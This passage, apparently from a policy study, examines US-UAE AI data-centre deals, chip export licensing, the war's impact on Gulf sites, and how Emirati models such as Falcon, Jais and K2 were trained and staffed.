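In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, whose researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, describes how the companies divide the work. Khazna, a developer that G42 controls, builds the data centres, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud service in them. Core42, G42's cloud company, adds software that encrypts customers' data, so that a foreign government could obtain the files but not read them.

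At the time of the visit, Khazna was building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. They would have room for the equivalent of 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The expected customers were ministries and companies whose data cannot legally leave the country. M42, a health company in the G42 group, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project and was already using a lot of G42's capacity.

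Emirati companies do more here than a landlord in Johor that rents space to ByteDance, because they build the sites and Core42 shares some of the operator's work. But Microsoft wanted the three centres for inference, so the people working in them would not see anyone train a frontier model.

Khazna has experience building data centres, but its timetable for the 100-megawatt centre in the emirate of Ajman was optimistic. It announced the centre in October 2024 and expected to finish in 15 to 18 months. More than two years later, it was still only about to deliver the centre, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

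In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) said its planned spending in the UAE between 2023 and 2029 came to $15.2 billion. It had already brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, and had new licences to bring in much faster GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. An H100 does a little over three times as many calculations per second as an A100. If Microsoft counted by raw speed, the two batches together would equal about 26,000 H100s, or roughly a third of what the three centres could hold. Microsoft uses the chips it has in the UAE to serve its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Emirati customers can use frontier models that run inside the country.

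Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 countries. Nearly 100 of the employees were engineers, who developed Microsoft products and helped customers use them. The company also counted 1,400 local partner firms with nearly 45,000 professionals, but being a Microsoft partner does not require any knowledge of training models.

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Abu Dhabi, which is separate from the data centres, is a more promising place to learn. Its staff have doctorate-level training and include specialists in large models and in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They have worked with outside researchers to train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Kenya and other African countries. An Emirati researcher who joined such a project could pick up useful tacit knowledge.

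### The assurance agreement

Microsoft's investment came with a contract between Microsoft and G42 called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the companies drafted in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and checks on customers. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 is not allowed to use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces.

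CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The export licence conditions covered inspections, record-keeping, monitoring of the computers and prompt reports of any breach. G42 told the researchers that it applied more than 100 further controls from a standard American government catalogue. G42 also said it looked especially closely at customers who wanted to train frontier models.

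The researchers found these claims plausible but couldn't verify them on a visit. They added that commercial controls mainly protect against criminals and may not stop the intelligence service of a state such as China. The UAE government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation but had no say in the text. The study is critical enough of G42 to suggest that this funding did not determine its conclusions.

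Controls like these also limit what a host can learn. If they work, they stop local technicians, as well as Chinese spies, from opening a tenant's files.

### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. The foreign partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco from the United States and SoftBank from Japan. At the launch the partners said that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

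The wider campus follows the same pattern. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) described the intended tenants as big American cloud companies and other large enterprises, serving customers within about 3,200 kilometres. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* quotes Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, as saying "American companies will operate the data centres". Both statements suggest that the campus will mainly run inference for the region. Nobody has ruled out training, and a cluster of this size could do a lot of it.

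As of December 2026, customers probably cannot use any of the UAE-US AI campus yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished two buildings, with 200 megawatts between them, and is starting to commission them, which means testing the power, cooling and machines before customers' work begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the site by satellite, estimates that the two buildings could hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. That is about ten times what Microsoft had licences for a year earlier. Epoch AI expected the full gigawatt around the start of 2028, but it made that forecast before the war with Iran.

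OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi now goes well beyond the campus. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services in November 2026. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE could become OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder. Customers learn to use OpenAI's models and shareholders may receive its accounts, but neither role comes with a place on the team that trains the models.

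### American chip licences, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, American companies have needed a government licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. The Biden administration gave Microsoft some licences with security conditions, including one in late 2024 for a centre that Microsoft operated itself.

In January 2025 the same administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers. An American cloud company could have got a single approval for data centres in many countries, while an Emirati company would have needed one specific to its country, with a tighter cap on chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and at first it promised a replacement. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that there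 would not be one.

Chip exports to the Gulf still needed a licence after the diffusion rule was scrapped, because an older requirement remained in force. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes months of delay while US officials worried about the UAE's relationship with China and pressed it to make the investments it had promised. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company, enough for about 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in each country. G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a first batch.

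In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its clusters in the UAE. The system would let American officials check that nobody was using the clusters in breach of export rules.

The biggest change came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. These groups determine which goods need an export licence. D:3 and D:4 restrict goods useful for chemical, biological and missile programmes, while A:5 includes close American allies. Emirati officials had long resented being in D:4 alongside Yemen and Pakistan.

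Much of the rule is unrelated to AI and makes it easier to send the UAE drones, satellites, and equipment for oil production and nuclear power. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which contains the rule's text, keeps the licence requirement for AI chips but exempts listed buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
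| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No |
| MGX, a state-backed AI investor | Yes, but officials intend to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Yes |

Every end user of the chips must also be on the list, so G42 can't buy chips without a licence and then pass them to a company that needs one.

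Just Security wrote that the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. This is nearly true for chips until April 2027, but an Emirati start-up or a university outside the government still needs a licence. The rule favours the biggest local company and the foreign tenants over smaller local firms that might compete with them, much as the newer American rule does in Malaysia.

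### Selling G42 to keep the chips

G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or obtain a new approval. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define that phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that creating a new company based in the United States was another option. G42 declined to comment. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg report, says that G42 had made no final decision.

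In 1976, Taiwan paid an American company for knowledge and kept ownership of the institute that received it. The UAE may instead give up ownership of its leading AI company, G42, in return for machines. Emirati engineers at G42 would keep their jobs and skills, and might learn more if an American owner sent experienced people to work with them. But that owner would decide what they worked on, and might see little reason to fund models that competed with its own.

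### For and against the July change

The Commerce Department justified easing export controls mainly by pointing to the UAE's alliance with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for American security interests, including in the war with Iran. According to the rule, the UAE has also built up its own export controls, and an American export officer works there to watch for diversion. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

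Another argument is that the UAE will get AI infrastructure from someone, so the United States should supply it. Microsoft executives told CSIS that once a country runs on American cloud services, switching to those of China's Huawei becomes very expensive. CSIS was sceptical, and G42's plans give some reason for doubt. The company has bought from several chip makers and wants its software to run on any of their chips. It was the largest customer of the American chip start-up Cerebras and ran one of Cerebras's clusters in California.

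Just Security's main objection is that Chinese companies will find it easier to rent American chips in the Gulf, because the limits on remote access were conditions of the licences that listed buyers no longer need. That was a serious gap in July, but the American rule of November 2026 on remote computing seems to close much of it. Just Security also objects that the UAE made no new public security commitments, and that Washington now has less say over how well Gulf data centres protect model weights.

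G42's past ties to Chinese technology companies make people more nervous about it hosting American AI data centres. It once owned shares in ByteDance and in the Chinese hardware makers Honor and xFusion, and used Huawei equipment in its data centres. G42 told CSIS that it sold the shares in November 2023 and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the hardware being removed.

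G42's break with China left other Emirati ties to the country in place. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei. China often retaliates when a country removes Chinese companies' equipment, but it did not complain publicly in this case, and CSIS wondered if the two governments had a quiet understanding. American critics also worry about DarkMatter, an Emirati company that spied on journalists and activists. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it after a scandal in 2019. Helberg told Congress that G42 had cut its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough checks.

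Critics also suspect that private interests helped the UAE get AI chips. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business. In a report, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee also object to a $2 billion investment that MGX made using the business's digital currency. Helberg denied that the stake purchase had won the UAE its chips, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has formally found improper conduct.

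The strongest argument for the change is that American companies operate most of the large sites and that G42 has accepted unusual scrutiny. But much of that scrutiny now depends on G42's cooperation and on contracts the public can't read. The government had a simpler form of control when it could refuse to renew a licence, and the April 2027 deadline is all that remains of that control.

### Data centres in a war

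The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

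By September the UAE was revising its plans. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, says the single 26-square-kilometre campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some data centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone interceptors and jamming equipment. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue with some added protection. G42 told Reuters work was progressing as planned.

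The war weakens the Gulf's main commercial attraction, which was speed. Just Security reports an estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, compared with two years in the United States. Together, a six-month delay, a 10% increase in construction costs (excluding the computers) and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital would probably reduce the return below what the same investment would earn in America.

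For an Emirati hoping to learn from foreign colleagues, losing those colleagues may matter more than losing buildings. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, against more than half in Saudi Arabia and more than 90% in Israel. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can leave when missile attacks begin, and they take their tacit knowledge with them.

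### Nvidia's troubles

The Gulf's plans also depend heavily on one supplier, Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the company's main salesman for national AI projects and knows the Gulf's leaders personally.

Two analysts who spoke to Hancock expected Nvidia to honour its contracts. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute noted that the deals are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who also co-wrote the CSIS study, expected more attention to compliance and fewer splashy announcements. The larger risk is in Congress, where the scandal has helped members who want tighter chip controls and are trying to attach several bills to the annual defence law. G42 is negotiating its status before April and, even if Nvidia recovers quickly, would prefer not to do so during an argument about Chinese espionage.

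### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It buys its own chips rather than only renting out space for other companies' chips, and it received at least some of Nvidia's newest ones in December 2025. Some government services reportedly run on them. Humain is also planning a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, the American AI company that Elon Musk founded, which would put xAI's computing and Humain's chips under related management.

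Far more computing capacity has been announced than built. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2026 it announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000, less than a twentieth of that number, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Large-scale deployment is due to start in mid-2027. Humain and the developer DataVolt have also started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new export status, so Humain still has to apply for licences.

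Like YTL in Malaysia, Humain can let its own researchers train models on the chips it owns. But Just Security reports that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models. If Humain leases most of its capacity to xAI and government departments, its staff will become good at running a cloud service but get much less practice training models.

Humain could also benefit from a proposed law on "data embassies". A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the law of a foreign country governs the data. Estonia has one in Luxembourg, with copies of government records that would survive an attack on Estonia. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would offer similar arrangements to companies. A foreign government could have a data centre to itself, with privileges like those of an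 embassy. A company could run one under its home country's law if the two governments agreed. A Saudi provider such as Humain could store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country.

Under the law, Saudi Arabia would give up some of its legal authority over foreign-run data centres, including some power to demand a tenant's model weights. This would reassure foreign customers who distrust Saudi courts, at least on paper, though they would still have to consider the risk of Iranian missile strikes. It would also make it harder for Saudi Arabia to learn from the data centres it hosts.

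### What Emirati and Saudi staff can learn

What people learn depends on whose payroll they are on and what their employer does.

| Work | Example | Skills a local employee could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining sites | Khazna, DataVolt | Construction, power, cooling and physical security |
| Running a cloud service | Core42, Humain | Keeping thousands of chips busy, fixing failures, isolating customers |
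| Working for a foreign company's local office | Microsoft, OpenAI | Fitting models to customers' needs, with some training if the company puts that work there |
| Using the models | Ministries, oil companies, banks | Choosing, testing and supervising AI tools |
| Training models on chips the employer controls | G42, Humain | Data preparation, training methods and judgement about failing runs |

Khazna's staff have probably gained the most from hosting so far, and they can sell what they know abroad, much as Irish contractors now build data centres across Europe. G42 already saw itself as an exporter, since it planned a 1-gigawatt data centre in Kenya before Microsoft joined the project.

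Core42's engineers are closer to frontier AI, because every model developer needs people who can keep a very large cluster running, and few people can. Their skill would help a local laboratory that already had researchers, but it couldn't replace those researchers. G42 also didn't need American tenants in Abu Dhabi to acquire this skill, since it was running a Cerebras cluster in California before Stargate UAE existed.

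People learn to train models only by doing training work. Emirati teams have done some of it, and they released their Jais and Falcon models before construction began on Stargate UAE, so that campus can't explain how they started. Hosting may still help them indirectly. A government that accepts American tenants also gets chips for its own companies, and G42 can assign some of those chips to researchers. The researchers would then gain training experience through the hosting deal without learning anything from the tenants.

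Some Emiratis do work beside American AI specialists. In July 2026 the two countries' armed forces set up a joint task force in Abu Dhabi. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the task force brings together experts in AI, data and cybersecurity. They work on intelligence, protecting infrastructure and monitoring regional threats. The Emirati members could learn a lot about using AI in war, which is a separate concern, but that opportunity comes from the military alliance and would exist without a data centre.

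Microsoft has also promised to teach AI skills to a million people in the UAE by the end of 2027, including 120,000 government employees. As in Malaysia, training on this scale means courses in using AI tools.

Satellite images show how many buildings a site has, but not whether the machines inside are answering users' questions or training a model. Microsoft gives the number of its engineers, but not how many are Emirati, what they are allowed to see or where they go when they leave. The public doesn't know the conditions in the individual chip licences, or how much of Stargate UAE's capacity Emirati researchers will be able to use for training. American officials may know more through G42's monitoring system, but it tracks who uses the machines, not what those users learn. Finding that out would require records that track individual workers over time, as Norway's registers did for factory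 workers, and neither Gulf state publishes anything similar.

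## Where the Emirati AI models came from

The UAE builds large language models as well as hosting data centres for American ones. Emirati organisations released their first strong models in 2023, and a university in Abu Dhabi released a family of six in September 2026. The models do not seem to have come after the data centres, nor do their developers seem to have learned from the foreign tenants, which suggests that hosting did not teach the country to build them. However, it is harder to separate hosting from the money, chips and partners that the models needed.

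### Falcon and Jais

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B in May 2023. It trained the 40-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Falcon-180B followed in September, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100s. TII rented the chips for both models from Amazon's cloud and did not publish which country they were in. Engineers from LightOn, a start-up in Paris, helped develop Falcon, and some of them left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML.

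Jais, a model for Arabic and English with 13 billion parameters, came out in August 2023. Inception, a G42 company, developed it with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras. The partners trained it on about 395 billion tokens in Santa Clara, California, using 16 Cerebras machines in Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras had built for G42.

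Cerebras's engineers helped train Jais, so the project was more like Taiwan's RCA licence than anything planned for Stargate UAE. The sellers also had similar motives, since RCA was short of money when it taught Taiwan to make chips, and G42 provided 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023. But G42 got this help as the customer of a data centre in California, not as the host of one in Abu Dhabi.

Stanford University's AI Index credited researchers in the UAE with three notable models in 2023, which put the country ninth in the world, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. Microsoft did not invest in G42 until 2024, so the Emirati teams had started without it. But in late 2024, technology and business people in the UAE told CSIS that the early Emirati models Jais and Falcon were too unreliable for many industrial uses, and that they used American models instead.

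### The K2 models

MBZUAI trained its first K2 model, with 65 billion parameters, in 2024. In May 2025 it set up the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) to train models on a larger scale. According to Middle East AI News, the institute centred on a laboratory in Sunnyvale, in Silicon Valley. It also has offices in Abu Dhabi and Paris.

In December 2025, IFM released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. It trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, then on nearly 3 trillion more that included many worked solutions to problems. In January 2026, MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras announced K2 Think V2, a version of K2-V2 with further training in reasoning (MBZUAI, 2026). The first K2 Think had started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, so the second version replaced a Chinese base model with MBZUAI's own.

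K2 Horizon, the family released in September 2026, ranges from a model small enough to run on a watch to a flagship with 375 billion parameters. The flagship is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for any one token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips | Training site | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 384 A100s | Amazon's cloud, country not published | TII, with LightOn |
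| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | Up to 4,096 A100s | Amazon's cloud, country not published | TII, with LightOn |
| Jais | 13 billion | 395 billion | 16 Cerebras CS-2s | Santa Clara, California | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | About 3,200 H200s (estimate) | Not published | IFM |
| K2 Think V2 | 70 billion | K2-V2's, plus further training | Unknown | Unknown | IFM, with G42 and Cerebras |
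| K2 Horizon flagship | 375 billion (23 billion active) | 17 trillion | H200s | Not published | IFM |

The institute is unusually open about almost everything except where its chips are. *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), its technical reports on the two models, describe the servers and the network between them but not their location.

The Nvidia H200 chips that trained K2-V2 were probably outside the UAE. The H200 went on sale in 2024, when the UAE already needed an American licence for such chips, and the publicly known licences before November 2025 went mainly to Microsoft. K2-V2 came out only a month later. The K2 team used the same type of server for K2 Horizon, but G42's November 2025 licence was for Blackwell chips, a newer generation. The chips G42 gained from its deal with Washington therefore do not seem to have trained K2 Horizon.

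### Batch sizes and loss spikes

The K2 reports also illustrate the know-how a host would need to acquire. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. After each batch of text, software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Larger batches keep more chips busy but mean fewer adjustments for the same amount of text, so developers have to compromise.

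For K2-V2, a formula fitted to small experiments gave a batch size of 1,136 sequences, each 8,192 tokens long. The team chose 1,200 because that suited the number of chips. Each group of eight chips handled three sequences at a time, which implies 3,200 chips (1,200 ÷ 3 × 8).

Choosing the batch size for the K2 Horizon flagship was harder. The team initially planned batches of 67 million tokens, close to the size the Chinese company DeepSeek had published for its V3 model. It then tested equivalent batch sizes on three small models, and halving the batch lowered the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1%. On text held back from training, the improvement was only 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and the third got slightly worse. The evidence was mixed and the flagship run was too expensive to repeat, so the team used its judgement and halved the batch.

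Small experiments can also mislead a newcomer into choosing the wrong training data for a large model. When the team compared three mixtures of training data, the mixture that worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters was the one the team predicted would be worst at 32 billion. Small models learn quickly from mathematics and worked examples but soon stop improving, while bigger models get more out of ordinary web text.

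Even a well-planned run can go wrong. The loss normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps, and the team has to decide whether to wait or to go back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Going back wastes computing, and most jumps are harmless. For K2-V2, the team wrote software that restarted the run only when two conditions held over a window of recent steps:

lowest loss in the window > T₁ and highest loss in the window > T₂

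A brief jump fails the first condition because the loss soon drops back below T₁, and a long but shallow rise fails the second. The K2 Horizon flagship run used a window of ten steps, with T₁ at 0.97 and T₂ at 1.2. These values are specific to that run, and the team warns that other runs need new ones if their loss settles in a different range.

Near step 199,555 of the flagship model's first training phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software restarted from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at almost the same place. Six more attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them failed there. An engineer then restarted from step 196,000, and the run got past that point. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again, and it restarted more than forty times from the same checkpoint until someone went back to an earlier one.

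The team deliberately lets the software get stuck like this, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that the checkpoint itself may be bad. An engineer then has to decide how far to roll back. The team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times over the flagship's two main training phases.

Knowledge of this kind builds up within a team. While extending K2-V2 to handle texts of 128,000 tokens, the K2 team found that it had set one number in the model's system for tracking word positions to a tenth of what it should have been. It used the higher value from the start of the equivalent stage for K2 Horizon. The team also took some methods from outside researchers' public papers, including work on batch sizes by Shane Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras.

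The K2 team has now published its own methods too, along with 380 checkpoints, its training logs and its code. Judging by the experience of Collins's laser builders, a laboratory with no experience probably could not learn to train a model from these alone. But it would learn far more from them than a data centre technician would from a tenant's locked racks, and people in every country can download them.

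### Lessons from other companies' models

The K2 team also trained K2-V2 on the output of other companies' models. It collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions with their reasoning. It added a dataset from Nvidia whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, and question-and-answer pairs it had generated with a small model from the French company Mistral.

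These reasoning traces probably made a large difference. Before K2-V2 was trained on them, it solved none of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition. It solved 53% after three stages of training that included them, and 47% after the fourth. The team also changed other parts of the data in these stages, so the traces may not account for all of the improvement.

K2 Horizon relied on this method even more. About 10 trillion tokens of its training data are synthetic, including 800 billion tokens of mathematics from Qwen3-32B and 424 billion from GPT-OSS-120B. The team didn't check most of the solutions because it judged that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of correct reasoning.

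MBZUAI calls K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", and this is fair in that the university controls the weights, data and code. It trained the K2-V2 base from scratch, so the UAE has reached the "build" level of capability and not just "adapt". But the K2 team could teach its models to reason as they do only because American and Chinese companies had already released the weights of models that could. This is a kind of spillover, but it didn't depend on any of those companies having a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

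### How far behind the frontier

The K2 Horizon flagship scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1, then the leading model. If both scores are from the same version of the index, the flagship was 19 points behind the frontier.

K2 Horizon was also slightly behind the best free models. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* page lists ten results under the index's headings, alongside those of several rivals. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better on nine of them. Several of the gaps are tiny, and GLM 5.2 has twice as many parameters. The largest relative gap was in research-level physics, where K2 Horizon scored 8.6% and GLM 5.2 scored 20.9%. K2 Horizon did better on some tests outside the index, such as a demanding one that requires a model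 to use many software tools.

IFM describes the model's performance as "frontier-class", but its comparison leaves out the strongest American models. The Anthropic model it includes is Claude Sonnet 5, from a line that Anthropic ranks below Opus and Fable. It is fairer to say that the UAE can now make a competitive open-weight model, which very few countries can do. An Emirati company that wanted the most capable downloadable model would probably have chosen a Chinese one.

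### Did the UAE lack computing?

The rule of thumb used for Malaysia's MaLLaM works here too, if one counts only the active parameters. For the K2 Horizon flagship it gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 or H200 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the flagship needed about 70,000 chip-days. According to CSIS, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, enough in principle to finish the job in less than a day and a half. A run this size can't use that many chips efficiently, but a thousand of them, drawing about 2 megawatts, could finish it in ten weeks.

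K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model needed almost twice as many operations as the flagship, because it uses all of its parameters for every token and was trained on more text. Training all six models took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 100-megawatt site could perform in about five days. If failed experiments and generating synthetic data tripled that, the site would still need only about two weeks.

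| Training run | Approximate operations | Time on 55,000 H100s at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jais | 3 × 10²² | 24 minutes |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| K2-V2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 days |
| K2 Horizon flagship | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 days |
| K2 Horizon, all six models | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 days |

Falcon-180B needed about one and a half times as much computing power as the K2 Horizon flagship, and TII rented that power in 2023. The K2-V2 cluster of about 3,200 chips would have needed only around 6 megawatts of electricity. A shortage of large local data centres therefore did not hold Emirati models back, and the UAE did not need to host such centres to train them.

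The answer could change if the UAE tried to match frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 200 times as many as the K2 Horizon flagship. That much computation would take a 100-megawatt site almost nine months, while the first two buildings of the UAE-US campus, with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, could do it in about two. A developer that couldn't rent this much capacity elsewhere would benefit from having it at home, if it had the right to use the machines.

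### Where the people came from

Just Security reports an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there. If that is right, the country has imported most of its talent. The share is over 50% for Singapore and nearly 70% for the United States, so they also rely on people who studied abroad, but much less. The UAE's economy as a whole depends on foreigners, who make up 89% of the population according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

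The K2 models fit this pattern. Both technical reports list Eric Xing and Hector Liu as contacts. Xing, the president of MBZUAI and founder of IFM, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Liu directs IFM's laboratory in Silicon Valley. When it launched K2 Horizon, MBZUAI (2026) said that its three offices let it develop models in the UAE while hiring in the world's leading AI centres. It is unclear how much of the training work was done by staff in Abu Dhabi and how much by staff in Sunnyvale or Paris.

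Taiwan had to persuade its engineers to come home from California, whereas the UAE has opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, where experienced engineers already live. This gives MBZUAI access to people who may have learned their skills at American companies, and that access doesn't depend on data centres in the Gulf. However, if most of the experienced staff stay in Sunnyvale, the UAE will own the models but have little of the expertise within its borders.

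The UAE ranked first in the world for growth in the concentration of AI talent, which rose 121% between 2019 and 2025, according to a senior Emirati official who cited Stanford's AI Index (The Daily Tribune, *UAE tops global ranking in AI talent growth*). But Ray and colleagues quote another Stanford ranking that puts the country 26th of 32 for the concentration itself. The rankings can both be true if the UAE started from a very low level.

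MBZUAI is also training people locally. Nearly 80% of its graduates work in the UAE's AI sector in their first year, according to the technology news site TechRound. But the figure covers every kind of AI job, few of which probably involve training large models. Where people studied is also an imperfect guide to where they learned to train large models, since someone with a French doctorate may have first dealt with a sudden rise in training loss in Abu Dhabi.

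### What hosting may have contributed

One could argue that hosting and building are less separate than this account suggests. G42 is a partner in Stargate UAE and also helped produce Jais and K2 Think V2. State wealth pays for both data centres and researchers. The UAE's readiness to host American companies has brought its leaders into regular contact with the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and eventually got G42 its own chip licences. In MBZUAI's announcement of K2 Horizon, Xing gave some of the credit to the UAE's early decision to build its own AI.

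Ray and colleagues offer some support for this view. They attribute the UAE's rapid progress to long-term planning, quick decisions and state investment, and treat data centres and research as parts of one national strategy. They score the country 17.3 out of 25 for AI readiness. Google paid for the study, and the UAE embassy funds other work at the same centre, so readers should treat the praise with some caution. The scores also suggest that hosting is not a source of skill, since the AI talent pool got 2 out of 5, the lowest mark on the list.

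The argument about money is the strongest, but it shows more that wealth helped bring about both the hosting and the models than that hosting led to the models. The UAE's wealth comes largely from oil and investments funded by oil. The country could spend it on researchers with or without a foreign campus, and was already doing so in 2023. The partnership with Cerebras also began with G42 buying computers in California. Johor's rents and Virginia's tax exemptions suggest that a poorer country hosting the same data centres would not get a comparable research budget from them.

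The argument that hosting helps by bringing in chips is stronger for future Emirati models than for past ones. The K2 team trained K2-V2 before G42's licensed chips had arrived in any quantity. If IFM uses G42's new chips for its next models, hosting will have helped, because the UAE obtained those chips as part of a wider bargain with the United States.

Hosting may already be helping Emirati developers reach users. IFM offers K2 Horizon through several cloud services, including Compass, which belongs to G42's Core42. A company that can serve a model from local data centres can sell it to ministries and hospitals whose data must stay in the country. The income and feedback could help developers build better models. But Microsoft can use the same data centres to offer those customers stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

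## National AI programmes in China, South Korea, France and India

The UAE built models and invited American data centres at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell how far it would have got without the data centres. China, South Korea, France and India are easier to judge, because developers in all four have trained language models from scratch, and none of the four is known to have had a foreign-run frontier data centre when that work began. The comparison is still imperfect, since American companies have long run ordinary cloud regions in South Korea, France and India, and all three now plan to host much more. China is the clearest case, because foreign cloud companies can operate there only through Chinese partners.

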